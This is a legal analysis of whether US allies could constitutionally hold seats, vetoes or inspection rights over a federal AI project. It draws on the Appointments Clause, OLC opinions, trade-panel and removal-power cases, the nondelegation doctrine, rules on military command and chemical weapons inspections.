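Allies that want a vote would do better, at least under the Appointments Clause, if the board belonged to a separate international organisation, as in the Forethought design. The 1996 OLC memorandum strongly supports this. OLC believed at the time that an officer had to hold a position of employment within the federal government. It concluded that members of international bodies who did not represent the United States were not officers because they held no such position, citing an 1898 Attorney General opinion and Alexander Hamilton's defence of the Jay Treaty.

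The Jay Treaty of 1794 is a better precedent than its age might suggest. Under it, the United States agreed to compensate British creditors who could not collect debts from before the Revolution, and a commission of five decided how much. Each government chose two members, and the fifth came from an agreement or, failing that, a draw of lots. Britain won the draw, so the British side had a majority on a commission that could order the United States to pay. Opponents of the treaty said that this violated the Appointments Clause. Hamilton replied that the commissioners were arbitrators between two countries and not officers in the strict sense. (The commission itself went badly. The American members walked out in 1799, and the two governments later agreed on a lump sum.)

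When OLC published its 1996 memorandum in 2002, it added a note calling the memorandum's treatment of appointments inadequate. In 2007 it dropped the requirement that an officer be a federal employee, which would have let Congress avoid the Appointments Clause by giving federal power to somebody who was not on the federal payroll. The new test depends on the power a person holds.

The 1996 conclusion about international bodies relied on the rule that OLC abandoned, but two other arguments support it. One concerns the source of the member's authority. The Justice Department opinion requires a share of the *federal* government's power, so it excludes people whose authority comes from an American state. A board member Japan appoints under a treaty seems to be in a similar position, though this is an inference from what OLC wrote about the states.

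The other argument is that many international posts are temporary. Hamilton also described the Jay commissioners as special agents for special purposes, which is consistent with the rule that an office must be continuing. In its 1899 report, the House committee reasoned that a person sent to negotiate a treaty held no office because the job involved no sovereign power. OLC replied that representing the country abroad is an exercise of sovereign power, and that a negotiator falls outside the clause only if the position is not continuing. This argument supports exempting an arbitrator who hears one dispute, but gives little support for exempting a director with a permanent seat.

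A permanent board must therefore rely on the source of its authority, which depends on the details of the project. If an international organisation buys its own chips, trains its own models and owns the results, its directors are using the organisation's power. But the Energy Department owns the example project. If a board in Geneva tells the department what to do with its data centres, a court could easily decide that the board is exercising federal power. OLC also said in 2007 that it was not considering the separate limits on giving power to people outside the federal government, which are the main obstacle to an allied veto.

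The American director is an officer, whatever the status of the other directors, because a continuing job representing the United States meets both parts of the test. This is consistent with current practice at the World Bank, for example, where the American governor and executive director need the Senate's consent.

### The trade panels that nobody has managed to overturn

Foreign citizens have given binding instructions to American agencies for more than thirty years. Under Chapter 19 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a company that objected to American anti-dumping duties on Canadian or Mexican goods could take its case to a five-member panel instead of an American court. The United States and the other country each chose two members, and they agreed on the fifth or drew lots for the right to choose. The panel applied American law. If it found a mistake in the agency's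 decision, it sent the decision back and the agency had to comply, and no American court could review the panel's reading of the statute.

Critics said that this violated the Appointments Clause. The panellists did the work of federal judges and told federal agencies what American law required, which looks like significant authority, yet nobody had appointed them as the clause prescribes. Critics also argued that the Constitution reserves such cases for real courts. Supporters answered that the panellists, like the Jay commissioners, served for one dispute and drew their authority from an agreement between countries.

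The courts have never decided whether the panel system is constitutional. Congress sent challenges on that question directly to the D.C. Circuit. In *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* (1997), that court dismissed a challenge because the coalition had not shown that the panels had injured it or its members. American lumber producers, who were more promising plaintiffs, sued in 2005 after a panel made the US International Trade Commission withdraw its finding that Canadian lumber threatened them. But the US and Canada settled the lumber dispute in 2006, and the court dismissed the producers' case, *Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports v. United States*, that December for lack of jurisdiction. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020, the USMCA, kept the panels.

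Courts dismissed the two cases on procedural grounds, so this history doesn't show whether the judges thought the appointments were valid. Still, Congress has approved these panels in several Acts, and courts give some weight to long practice. The panels are a much closer match for a body that settles disputes in the example project than for a board that runs the project every week. For example, a panel with foreign members could decide whether the United States had given an ally the computing time it paid for. It would be reviewing a decision already made, in a single dispute about a promise.

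Congress also included a fallback in the NAFTA legislation. If a court ruled that the panels could not bind an agency, the President could accept their decisions on behalf of the United States and order the agency to comply. The same arrangement would work for a project board. Allied members would vote, and the result would be a recommendation that an American officer could adopt or reject. The allies would lose the legal guarantee that their decisions would be carried out, but they would still have a formal vote, and a President who rejected the result would have to do so openly.

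### Would it help to set up a company?

Congress might instead charter a company to run the project and let the allies elect some of its directors as shareholders. The leading case on government companies is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which an artist sued Amtrak, the national passenger railway, under the First Amendment for refusing to display his political billboard. Amtrak argued that it was a private company, as its statute said. The Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for purposes of constitutional rights if the government created it by special law to serve public goals and permanently controls the appointment of most of its directors. In 2015, the Court also treated Amtrak as governmental in a separation-of-powers case.

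An AI company with a permanent American majority would probably meet the *Lebron* test, and a director who used its public powers would then need a proper appointment. OLC takes the same view of the corporate form, which it has said Congress may not use as an "artifice" to escape the Constitution's structure. Forethought's 52% American share could be awkward in this respect. The United States wants the majority in order to stay in charge, but if the body were an American company, the same majority would make it part of the government and put the allies' directors in doubt. (A body created by treaty might avoid this, since *Lebron* is about corporations that the government creates by its own law.)

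The government has a better argument that the company is private if it appoints only a minority of the directors. Comsat, the American member of Intelsat, was such a company. Congress provided for it in the 1962 satellite law, and the President appointed only three of its fifteen directors. But Comsat ran a communications business, and it is hard to imagine Congress putting the most capable federal AI system under a board that the government does not control.

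The allies could also ask for seats on the boards of the private laboratories that work for the department. A typical contractor does not hold an office, according to OLC, and neither do its directors. This is true only while the laboratory provides a service and the department makes the decisions, so a board seat would give an ally influence over how the laboratory does the work but very little over what happens to the model. Security rules on foreign influence over contractors would limit that influence further.

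### Who can dismiss a board member?

Even if their members are properly appointed, the allies will want them to be safe from dismissal. A seat is of little use to Britain if the President can fire the British member for voting the wrong way. The allies might therefore ask for a rule that only the government that chose a member can remove that member.

Putting foreign officials on a board inside the executive branch is now almost certainly unconstitutional. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused her of none of these, saying instead that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held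 that he could dismiss her. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so he must be able to remove at will the officials who use it on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions from removal at will.

A removal power held only by the British government would intrude on the presidency much more than the statute in that case, which at least let the President dismiss a trade commissioner who neglected the job. The Court also discussed the 1789 congressional debate over the first executive departments, in which some members argued that Congress could give the removal power to the President, to itself or to "any other person". The majority treated that view as having lost the debate, and a foreign government would clearly be an "other person".

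The President could remove an ally's official from the board even if that official has a job at home that the President has no power over. In the 1790s, the Chief Justice of the United States sat on a commission that bought back government debt. The Supreme Court explained that the President could remove him from the commission but not from his judgeship. The same logic would apply to a British official with a job in London. Britain could still tell its official to resign, so it would keep an informal power of recall.

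If a court struck down the removal rule, it would probably leave the seat in place, because the Supreme Court usually cuts out an invalid removal clause and keeps the rest of the statute. The disruption to the project might be small, since *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) held that a properly appointed officer's decisions are not automatically void just because the law gave that officer too much protection from dismissal. An invalid appointment is more damaging, because people who challenge it in time can usually get the officer's decision set aside. That could reopen contracts and votes going back years.

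#### How far the ruling goes

The majority left some room for other arrangements. It did not define executive power, and it noted that some offices Congress creates have none. It also set aside special courts such as the Tax Court and functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally performed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the Court did not directly address inferior officers. If the Secretary of Energy appointed the board's members, Congress might still be able to give them some protection from being dismissed by the Secretary. But that protection would not let a foreign government take over the power to dismiss them.

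If the Energy Department owns the AI project, I doubt the allies' lawyers could successfully argue that the project isn't executive in the relevant sense. They could point out that the case was decided on the powers to make binding rules, judge disputes and sue people in the government's name, and that a board that trains models does none of these things. But the department is an ordinary executive department under a Secretary whom the President can fire, and the board would control large sums of public money and perhaps military systems.

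Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and Presidents had long agreed to keep some functions at a distance from party politics. Her first example was managing nuclear energy, which is somewhat similar to managing dangerous AI. Her view would make it easier to have an independent American board. But she was defending laws that limited the President's reasons for dismissing someone, and defending a law that gave the decision to another country would go much further.

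#### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court protected a member of the board that runs the central bank. The President had tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve over an allegation of mortgage fraud, without giving her a proper chance to answer it. Five justices let her stay while her lawsuit continued and held that Congress may limit the President's power to dismiss the bank's governors. They relied on the history of two national banks, which Congress had created in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. At the second bank, the President chose only five of the 25 directors. Private shareholders chose the other 20, who answered only to those shareholders.

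The First and Second Banks of the United States are only a partial precedent for giving allies seats on the board. Both were public institutions partly owned by the government, and most of their directors answered to outside investors. Foreigners could buy shares in both banks, and many did, but Congress allowed only American citizens to become directors.

The Supreme Court also added in a footnote that it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. A "Federal Reserve for AI" would need its own historical precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for similar institutions from the founding period when they consider other agencies. For a body with foreign members, the best candidate is probably the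 Jay commission. The founders let foreigners on that commission help decide what the United States owed, but the commissioners settled old debts and did not run a federal programme. The exception may also not be very stable, since Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions.

A truly separate international organisation avoids most of this. The rule in *Slaughter* covers people under the President's "general administrative control", and a Japanese director of a treaty body is not one of them. Japan could appoint and dismiss that director as it pleased. Whether the *Slaughter* rule covers the director would probably depend on the same facts that determine whether the Appointments Clause does, such as who owns the computers and whose powers the board uses.

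### Pay from two governments

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause also bars anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States from accepting a present, payment, office or title from a foreign state unless Congress consents.

This creates a problem for the board inside the Energy Department. If the President solves the appointment question by making an Australian official a member, that person will hold an American office, and their Australian salary will become a payment from a foreign state. Congress would have to consent, or the official would have to leave the Australian government, which would defeat the purpose of the seat. A criminal statute (18 U.S.C. 219) also bars American public officials from acting as agents of a foreign principal if they have to register as such. Foreign officials are often exempt from registration while they do their own government's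 work, but it is far from clear whether that exemption would cover voting on an American board.

The rule on accepting pay or office from a foreign state also matters for Americans who join an international body. A delegate whom the President appoints and the United States pays has accepted nothing from a foreign state. The position is less certain if the organisation pays the delegate, or if its members elect an American official as chair, because its money and decisions come partly from foreign states even though it is not literally one itself. In the law on gifts to federal employees, Congress defined "foreign government" to include international organisations made up of governments.

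Congress already lets agencies lend employees to an international organisation in which the United States takes part. The loan can last up to five years at first, and the employees keep their federal status. Employees can also transfer to such an organisation and later return to their old jobs. Agencies and employees could probably use these laws for a new AI organisation if the United States joined it properly. Retired officers of the regular armed forces, who are likely candidates for a board concerned with military AI, need approval before they work for a foreign government, because the executive branch considers that they still hold a federal office.

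If Congress passes an Act for the project, it could remove most of the doubt by including a sentence of consent. Without that consent, people would have to rely on the executive branch's reading of the clause, since the courts have said little about it. Several lawsuits over President Trump's hotel income might have produced an authoritative ruling, but the Supreme Court ended the last of the main ones in 2021, after he left office, without deciding what the clause means.

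## Can an ally be given a veto?

A veto gives an ally more power than a seat on the board, because the ally can stop the project by itself even when it would be outvoted. Suppose the Energy Department wants to release a model's weights and the Dutch government refuses its consent. If the veto is only a promise from the President, the department can go ahead as soon as he changes his mind. If the veto is in a statute, going ahead would break the law unless a court found the statute unconstitutional. The Dutch might also have a veto that doesn't depend on American law if the model runs on computers in the Netherlands, since they could stop it by cutting the power.

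### A promise from the President

The easiest veto to grant, and to take back, is one over decisions that the law leaves to the Energy Department. The President can tell the Secretary to wait until all five allies agree. The D.C. Circuit accepted the general idea in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about a pesticide. It said its ruling did not reduce the executive's power to make international agreements that "constrain its own behavior", provided they stay within existing statutes and treaties.

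Under that condition, the veto covers only decisions that Congress has left open, and Congress can narrow those at any time. If Congress passed a law requiring the department to publish its weather models, the department would have to publish them even if it had promised to wait for Dutch consent. The promise could also fail for a training run that Congress had specifically funded, since a 1974 law restricts the President's power to withhold money that Congress has told an agency to spend.

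A presidential promise raises few constitutional problems, because the President can still overrule the Dutch by telling the Secretary to proceed. It is therefore consistent with *Trump v. Slaughter*, under which executive power belongs to the President alone. Overruling the Dutch would break international law if the promise was binding, but an American court would be unlikely to stop the department. Allies have accepted such promises even on the use of nuclear weapons. Britain did so in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which required each country's consent before the other used an atomic bomb.

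### A veto in a statute

An ally that wants protection against a president reversing course needs an Act of Congress. The main objection to such an Act is the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can delegate its power to make laws. Congress may let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority. The test is not demanding, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*.

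Courts have been more suspicious when the power goes to someone outside the government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set rules for the rest. If the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal and more than half of its miners agreed on maximum working hours, the limit bound everyone. Similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages, and a mine that refused to join the scheme paid a penalty tax. In a passage that Balkinization's *A modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017) quotes, Justice Sutherland complained that Congress had given the power to private people, whose interests might be opposed to those of the businesses they were regulating, rather than to an official body, "presumptively disinterested".

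No court seems to have decided which side of that line a foreign government falls on. The Dutch government is an official body and answers to voters, though not to American ones. It may also have domestic companies that compete with the American laboratories, which would make it more like the large coal producers.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in setting a federal charge. Telephone companies pay the charge into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the charge. The Court allowed this because the commission could revise the estimates and made the final decision. It relied on *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), which concerned a coal law that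 Congress had partly rewritten so that the industry's boards only proposed prices and a government agency approved, changed or rejected them. The challengers replied that the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court said that how often an agency disagrees does not matter, as long as nothing takes effect without its approval.

This makes an allied right to recommend very safe, even if the Secretary of Energy accepts every recommendation for ten years. The ruling's implications for a veto are less clear. The five allies could not make the department release anything, so in one sense nothing would take effect without the department's approval. But the department could not overrule a refusal, so it would not have full control.

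#### Laws that wait for somebody's consent

The best precedent for a statutory veto is probably the Supreme Court's decision in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). Congress had required federal inspection of tobacco at auction markets chosen by the Secretary of Agriculture, but the requirement applied to a market only if two thirds of the growers who voted were in favour. Warehousemen and auctioneers in North Carolina argued that this gave the growers legislative power. The Court disagreed because Congress had written the rule itself and had only made its application depend on a vote. It distinguished *Carter Coal*, where a group of producers could make the law and force it on a minority, and a 1928 Seattle case, where neighbours could block a home for elderly poor people, a harmless use of somebody else's land.

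A well-drafted allied veto could follow the same pattern. Congress would authorise the department to release weights, say what tests a model must pass, and make the authority conditional on the five allies' consent. Congress would then have made the rule, leaving the allies to decide whether a condition was met. The comparison is imperfect because the growers voted once on whether inspection would come to their market, while the allies would decide repeatedly about particular models. The more those decisions depend on policy, the less the allies' consent resembles a condition set by Congress.

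A later case about Amtrak shows the risk. Congress had told Amtrak and a federal agency to develop performance standards for trains together. Neither could adopt a version without the other's agreement, although an arbitrator could break a deadlock. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional. It treated Amtrak as private and thought the agency had lost too much control because it needed Amtrak's permission to adopt the version it preferred. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015, ruling that Amtrak was governmental. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is therefore no longer binding, but a challenger to an allied veto would repeat it.

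The allies could answer that federal law already gives state governors a veto over one kind of federal decision. Under a 1988 law, the Secretary of the Interior may permit gambling on certain land that a Native American tribe has newly acquired, but only if the state's governor agrees. A federal court in Oregon held this requirement invalid in 1994, but the appeals court upheld it in 1997, and another appeals court did the same in 2004. A governor, like an ally, is outside the federal government, yet can block this decision for his or her own reasons.

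In its May 1996 memorandum on the separation of powers, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) considered laws that require an outsider's agreement before the federal government can act. Some lawyers had argued that anyone whose agreement is required must be an officer under the Appointments Clause. OLC rejected this for state and local officials, Native American tribes and private persons, and disavowed its own earlier opinions to the contrary. It did not mention foreign governments, though the reasoning seems to fit them. In a footnote, it warned that giving federal power to outsiders can still raise "genuine questions" under nondelegation and the general separation of powers. OLC has since expressed doubts about the memorandum, so allies shouldn't rely on its Appointments Clause reasoning alone.

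#### Does foreign policy make a difference?

In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that nondelegation has played an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy than in domestic matters. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented and wants a much stricter doctrine, also accepted that delegations cause fewer problems in foreign affairs. These opinions give the allies only limited support, because both justices were explaining why Congress can give broad discretion to the President. The President has his own constitutional powers in this field, which the Dutch government lacks.

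In the case, Justice Kavanaugh was also concerned about power held by officials whom no elected person controls. He asked whom the people should blame for those officials' bad decisions. He was referring to independent American agencies, but the question is harder to answer for a veto held in The Hague. Justice Jackson, however, doubted that the rule against private delegation is an independent constitutional principle at all, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case.

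The general separation of powers is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot keep a veto over executive decisions. That rule stops Congress from expanding its own power outside the normal lawmaking process, so it doesn't directly forbid giving a veto to someone else. Under the looser test that OLC applied to other laws, a court asks whether the statute prevents the executive from doing the work the Constitution assigns to it and, if so, whether there is an overriding need. A Dutch veto over the release of a chemistry model would probably pass, because releasing such models isn't a duty the Constitution assigns to the President, but a veto over the use of a weapon might well fail.

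A statutory veto over civilian decisions is more likely than not to survive a constitutional challenge if Congress defines the decisions and gives standards for them. This is an inference from *Currin* and the cases about governors, and nobody can be confident of it until a court considers a veto held by a foreign government.

### When the allies make rules later

Members of a long project will want to add rules to its founding text as models improve. The D.C. Circuit's pesticide case concerned similar later decisions by a treaty's members. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, banned methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons. The parties deadlocked, met again in March 2004 and approved 8,942 tons, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported.

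The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed those amounts. The parties had also said that countries should take account of existing stocks, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought EPA had not done so properly. An American statute let EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol, so the group argued that the parties' decisions were law in the United States.

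Judge Randolph, writing for the court, rejected this. If the decisions were law, he wrote, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He avoided that problem by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation. He imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, followed by a meeting where officials agreed on a 45 mile-per-hour speed limit. He said nobody would think the officials' agreement had changed American law.

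The court read an unclear statute in a way that avoided a constitutional question, so its holding is narrower than the opinion's language. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited", and a note in the American Journal of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), describes the constitutional passage as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case. Congress could make the courts decide the constitutional question by stating plainly that the Energy Department must obey the allies' later decisions.

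The facts of the case also support a simple veto more than the ruling suggests. The ban on methyl bromide was in the treaty itself, and it applied unless the other parties agreed to an exception. The environmental group lost because it asked the court to enforce conditions that the parties had added later. A statute that forbids the release of weights without the allies' consent would contain its whole rule from the start. A duty to follow whatever safety rules the allies later adopt would be much closer to what worried the court.

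Congress has already legislated on how later international decisions enter American law. In the ozone legislation, it defined the Montreal Protocol to include future "adjustments" by the parties, which need no new ratification. But for methyl bromide, it required EPA to follow a phase-out schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule in force on 21 October 1998. Congress could use either method for an AI agreement, but tying the law to the terms in force on a fixed date would carry much less constitutional risk.

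#### Critics and defenders of international delegation

Scholars disagreed about the ruling, as they already had about delegating authority to international bodies. Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006), a post by a scholar whose work the court had cited, called the ruling potentially important. Critics of such delegation worry mainly about accountability, because voters cannot remove the members of an international body and Congress cannot easily correct its decisions. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that courts should therefore presume that these decisions have no direct effect in American law unless Congress or the treaty makers clearly provide for it. Under that approach, an allied veto could still work, but only if Congress explicitly provided for it.

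Others thought the court had gone too far. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether the decisions of international organisations are only political commitments. A decision can bind the United States internationally even if American judges will not enforce it, as the Supreme Court recognised two years later in *Medellín*. Cotter (2008) argued that the ruling itself violated the separation of powers by making a treaty body's decisions unenforceable against an agency.

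*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (Harvard Law Review, 2012) offers the most practical defence of delegating decisions internationally. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could not agree in advance on how to phase out a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers needed, so they left the exemptions to be decided later. Without that delegation, they could not have made the agreement. An agreement on advanced AI would probably also have to leave some decisions for later, because nobody can specify today which abilities would make a 2030 model too dangerous to release. But an American official could make those later decisions. Critics object to giving them to people whom Americans cannot vote out, and the defenders' best reply is that Congress can always repeal the statute.

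### Could foreigners control military use?

Presidents have accepted foreign control over American soldiers, and OLC has defended their right to do so. In 1996 the House considered a bill, H.R. 3308, to stop the President from placing American forces under United Nations control in peacekeeping operations. The bill denied money to any unit under UN "operational or tactical control" if the senior commander of the UN force was a foreigner, or an American who was not an officer on active duty. Congress could approve exceptions, and NATO operations were exempt. The President could also waive the ban by certifying 15 days in advance that the placement served national security and sending Congress a report on eleven subjects. In an emergency he could report up to 48 hours afterwards.

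In *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations* (1996), the Justice Department's OLC advised that the bill was unconstitutional. In OLC's view, the President, as Commander in Chief, alone chooses who directs American forces in an operation. Congress can set general rules for the military, but it cannot stop him from putting a foreign general in charge of a particular mission if he thinks it would go better that way. OLC also argued that the President needs to be free to negotiate about command, since a peacekeeping force's success may depend partly on its commander's nationality, or on whether local people see the force as belonging to the UN rather than to one country.

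OLC concluded that writing the restriction as a funding condition did not make it constitutional. Congress could refuse to pay for something, but it could not use a condition on money to take over a decision that the Constitution gives to the President. In OLC's view, the waiver did not fix the problem either, because Congress would still be attaching conditions to a core presidential power. OLC also noted that foreign commanders in this position would not hold federal offices, so the Appointments Clause was not an obstacle.

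OLC's main historical example was President Wilson's agreement in March 1918 to place American forces under the French general Ferdinand Foch, when a German offensive was threatening to split the Allied armies in France. General Pershing, the American commander, offered Foch his infantry, artillery and aircraft to use as he wished. But under an agreement at Beauvais in April, Foch directed strategy while each national commander kept control of his own army's tactics. A commander who thought an order endangered his army could appeal to his own government.

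This difference between operational control and ultimate command is essential to the argument. The 1996 opinion does not define it, but President Clinton's 1994 policy on peacekeeping did. Under that policy, a foreign commander with operational control could give tasks to American units for a particular mission and period, but could not change the mission the President had approved, split up the units, promote or discipline their members, or send them outside the agreed area. The President kept command and could take the troops back at any time.

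#### From soldiers to software

Some of this applies to AI. The 1996 opinion quotes Attorney General Robert Jackson's 1941 advice on whether the army could train British pilots, which said that the Commander in Chief may direct both "troops and equipment". A model that helps the Air Force choose targets is military equipment in this sense. In a joint operation, the President could probably let a British general decide which targets the model works on, or require the general's approval before anyone acts on its recommendations.

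The standing veto that the five allies want differs from Foch's command. His command was limited to one war, and Wilson could have withdrawn his troops. The allies' veto would last as long as the project and cover every conflict, including those in which they had no soldiers. If the veto is a presidential promise, the President can still break it, so he legally keeps ultimate command. The law on limiting armaments might require Congress to approve the promise first. OLC's opinion would help a President who wanted to ignore that law only a little, because choosing a commander for one mission is very different from accepting a permanent limit on a weapon. The opinion also has very little relevance to a model that designs batteries at an Energy Department laboratory.

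On OLC's reasoning, Congress could not impose a foreign veto that the President does not want, at least over the use of a model in battle. If the President alone chooses who directs American forces, Congress cannot require him to obey the German government in directing them. The courts have sometimes taken a broader view of Congress's power than OLC has. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship sailing from a French port. He had followed the President's orders, but Congress had authorised the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports.

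Even scholars who give Congress wide authority over the conduct of war tend to accept that it cannot place the armed forces under someone the President does not control. David Barron and Martin Lederman accepted this limit in 2008, although they argued that history offers little support for a President's right to ignore statutes about how to fight. A foreign veto over an operation comes very close to crossing that limit. Congress can, however, refuse to provide the weapon. If it funded the project for civilian purposes only, the President would have a much weaker claim that the law interferes with his command.

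### Computers on an ally's soil

Under the Forethought design, half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. A government that hosts a data centre can cut its electricity, send in the police or forbid its operators to run a particular job. The government holds these powers under its own laws, so neither the Appointments Clause nor the nondelegation doctrine applies to them, and a later Congress cannot repeal them.

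Allies that host American military bases have had this kind of control for decades. President Truman and Prime Minister Churchill announced in 1952 that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". Turkey could refuse the use of its territory for the Iraq war, though it could not veto the war itself. In March 2003 its parliament failed to approve the passage of American troops who were meant to invade Iraq from the north, and the United States had to send them another way.

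The Turkish case also shows that such a veto can be weak when there is an alternative. Suppose the five allies host half of the example project's computers in equal shares. If the Netherlands withdraws, the project loses a tenth of its capacity and the training run takes a little longer. If all five withdraw, it loses half. Even then, they could not prevent the use of a finished model if the United States kept a copy of the weights at home, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Dividing the key to the weights, as Forethought proposes, would solve this problem, because any four of the nine holders could keep the weights locked wherever the computers were.

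American law matters mostly at the beginning, when someone needs authority to spend the money, build abroad and export the technology. It matters for longer if the kill switch controls a data centre in Tennessee, because the foreign leader would be stopping federal equipment on American soil with permission from the United States. If that permission came only from the President, a later President could withdraw it and order engineers to disconnect the switch, though it would still work until they finished.

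### One veto, three decisions

Suppose Congress approves the example project and gives each of the five allies a veto over commercial release, military use and training runs above a certain size. The President signs the Act, and a few years later the allies begin to use their vetoes.

In the first scenario, the Netherlands blocks a training run because it thinks the safety tests are inadequate. A laboratory loses its contract for the run and sues, arguing that Congress gave federal power to a foreign government. The department would have a good chance of winning, because Congress created the project, could have forbidden large runs, and under *Currin* may allow them on condition that others agree. The department's case would be even stronger if the Act required the Dutch to name a test that the model had failed and to object within, say, 60 days, because they would then be applying a standard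 that Congress had set.

Japan might next refuse to let the department license a finished model to American companies. If the veto covers only government-owned weights, the result is probably the same, because no company has a right to buy them. But the Act might go further and require allied consent before private laboratories release comparable models. Japan could then hold back an American firm while a Japanese competitor caught up, which is very close to what the Supreme Court objected to in *Carter Coal*. For private models, Congress would be wiser to let the allies make recommendations but leave the decision to an American official.

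Finally, Germany refuses to let the armed forces use a model to select targets in a war that Germany opposes. The President's signature on the Act would not settle whether this veto is constitutional, since Presidents often sign laws containing provisions they consider unconstitutional, and a later President may take a different view. OLC would very likely advise the President that he could use the model, and Germany would be very unlikely to persuade an American court to stop him in the middle of a war. If the allies worry most about military use, they would do better to ask Congress to keep the project civilian, and to ask for a share of the key.

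## What may allied inspectors see and do?

An ally without a vote or veto can still ask to inspect the project. Inspection raises fewer constitutional problems than a veto because inspectors can't stop a training run, but they learn secrets. The United States already admits foreign inspectors under a chemical weapons treaty and a nuclear safeguards treaty, and it kept the power to turn them away under both.

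### How chemical weapons inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Cheating is easy to hide. Yoo points out in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) that a vat and two common industrial chemicals are enough to make mustard gas, and that a laboratory of 1,600 square feet could produce a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year. The Convention's inspectors therefore visit ordinary chemical plants as well as arsenals. A congressional study found that about 10,000 American sites might be subject to inspection. AI presents a similar difficulty, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one.

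The inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat of an international organisation in The Hague. In a routine inspection, they visit a plant that its government has declared and check that the declaration is accurate. They can interview staff, read records, take photographs and samples, and bring their own testing equipment.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any place in that state's territory, declared or not, and may send an observer. The treaty organisation's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to know how well the procedure would work against a country that resisted.

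### Yoo's objection

Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that the bills then before Congress to carry out the Convention gave federal power to people who could not constitutionally hold it. The inspectors would search private property, and federal law would punish anyone who obstructed them, so they would have much the same powers as federal law enforcement officers. They would also choose which plants to search, and no American official could review the choice. If they abused their position, the President could not dismiss them and Congress could not cut their funding. Yoo concluded that under *Buckley v. Valeo* they had to be officers of the United States, which they were not.

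The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had already answered this argument in 1996 with its rule that officers must be federal employees. Yoo replied that, under that rule, Congress could have avoided the result in *Buckley* by giving the election commission's powers to Common Cause, a private campaign group. Yoo's argument is stronger, since OLC later abandoned the rule.

But the inspectors have other defences. They find and report facts, which the Supreme Court in *Buckley* allowed even improperly appointed commissioners to do. The Harvard note *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* defines an international delegation as power to create obligations with the force of American law, and an inspection report creates no such obligations. Yoo could fairly answer that a factory owner admits the inspectors because federal law requires it. No court seems to have decided the question.

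Yoo also suggested two ways to save the inspections. Congress could rely on each plant owner's consent, or it could bar the use of inspectors' findings in criminal trials. Roger Pilon of the libertarian Cato Institute agreed with Yoo's analysis in Senate testimony but doubted that any remedy would work. If the United States required a judge's warrant before each search, other countries could do the same, and the inspections might no longer catch anyone.

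The objection is much weaker for the example project. Yoo would limit the Appointments Clause to people with discretionary power over the legal rights and duties of private parties. An allied inspector in the Energy Department's own data centre has no such power. The staff answer the inspector's questions because the Secretary of Energy has told them to, and the Secretary can withdraw that instruction. The objection becomes stronger again if inspectors can demand entry to a private laboratory or order a training run to stop.

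### What Congress did in 1998

Congress passed the implementing Act in October 1998, and it is now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. An American body called the National Authority must authorise every inspection. Federal employees accompany the inspectors, and one of them must be an FBI agent, except at plants where the United States is destroying its own chemical weapons. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not take part, presumably because companies feared they would look for other violations. The President can object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection.

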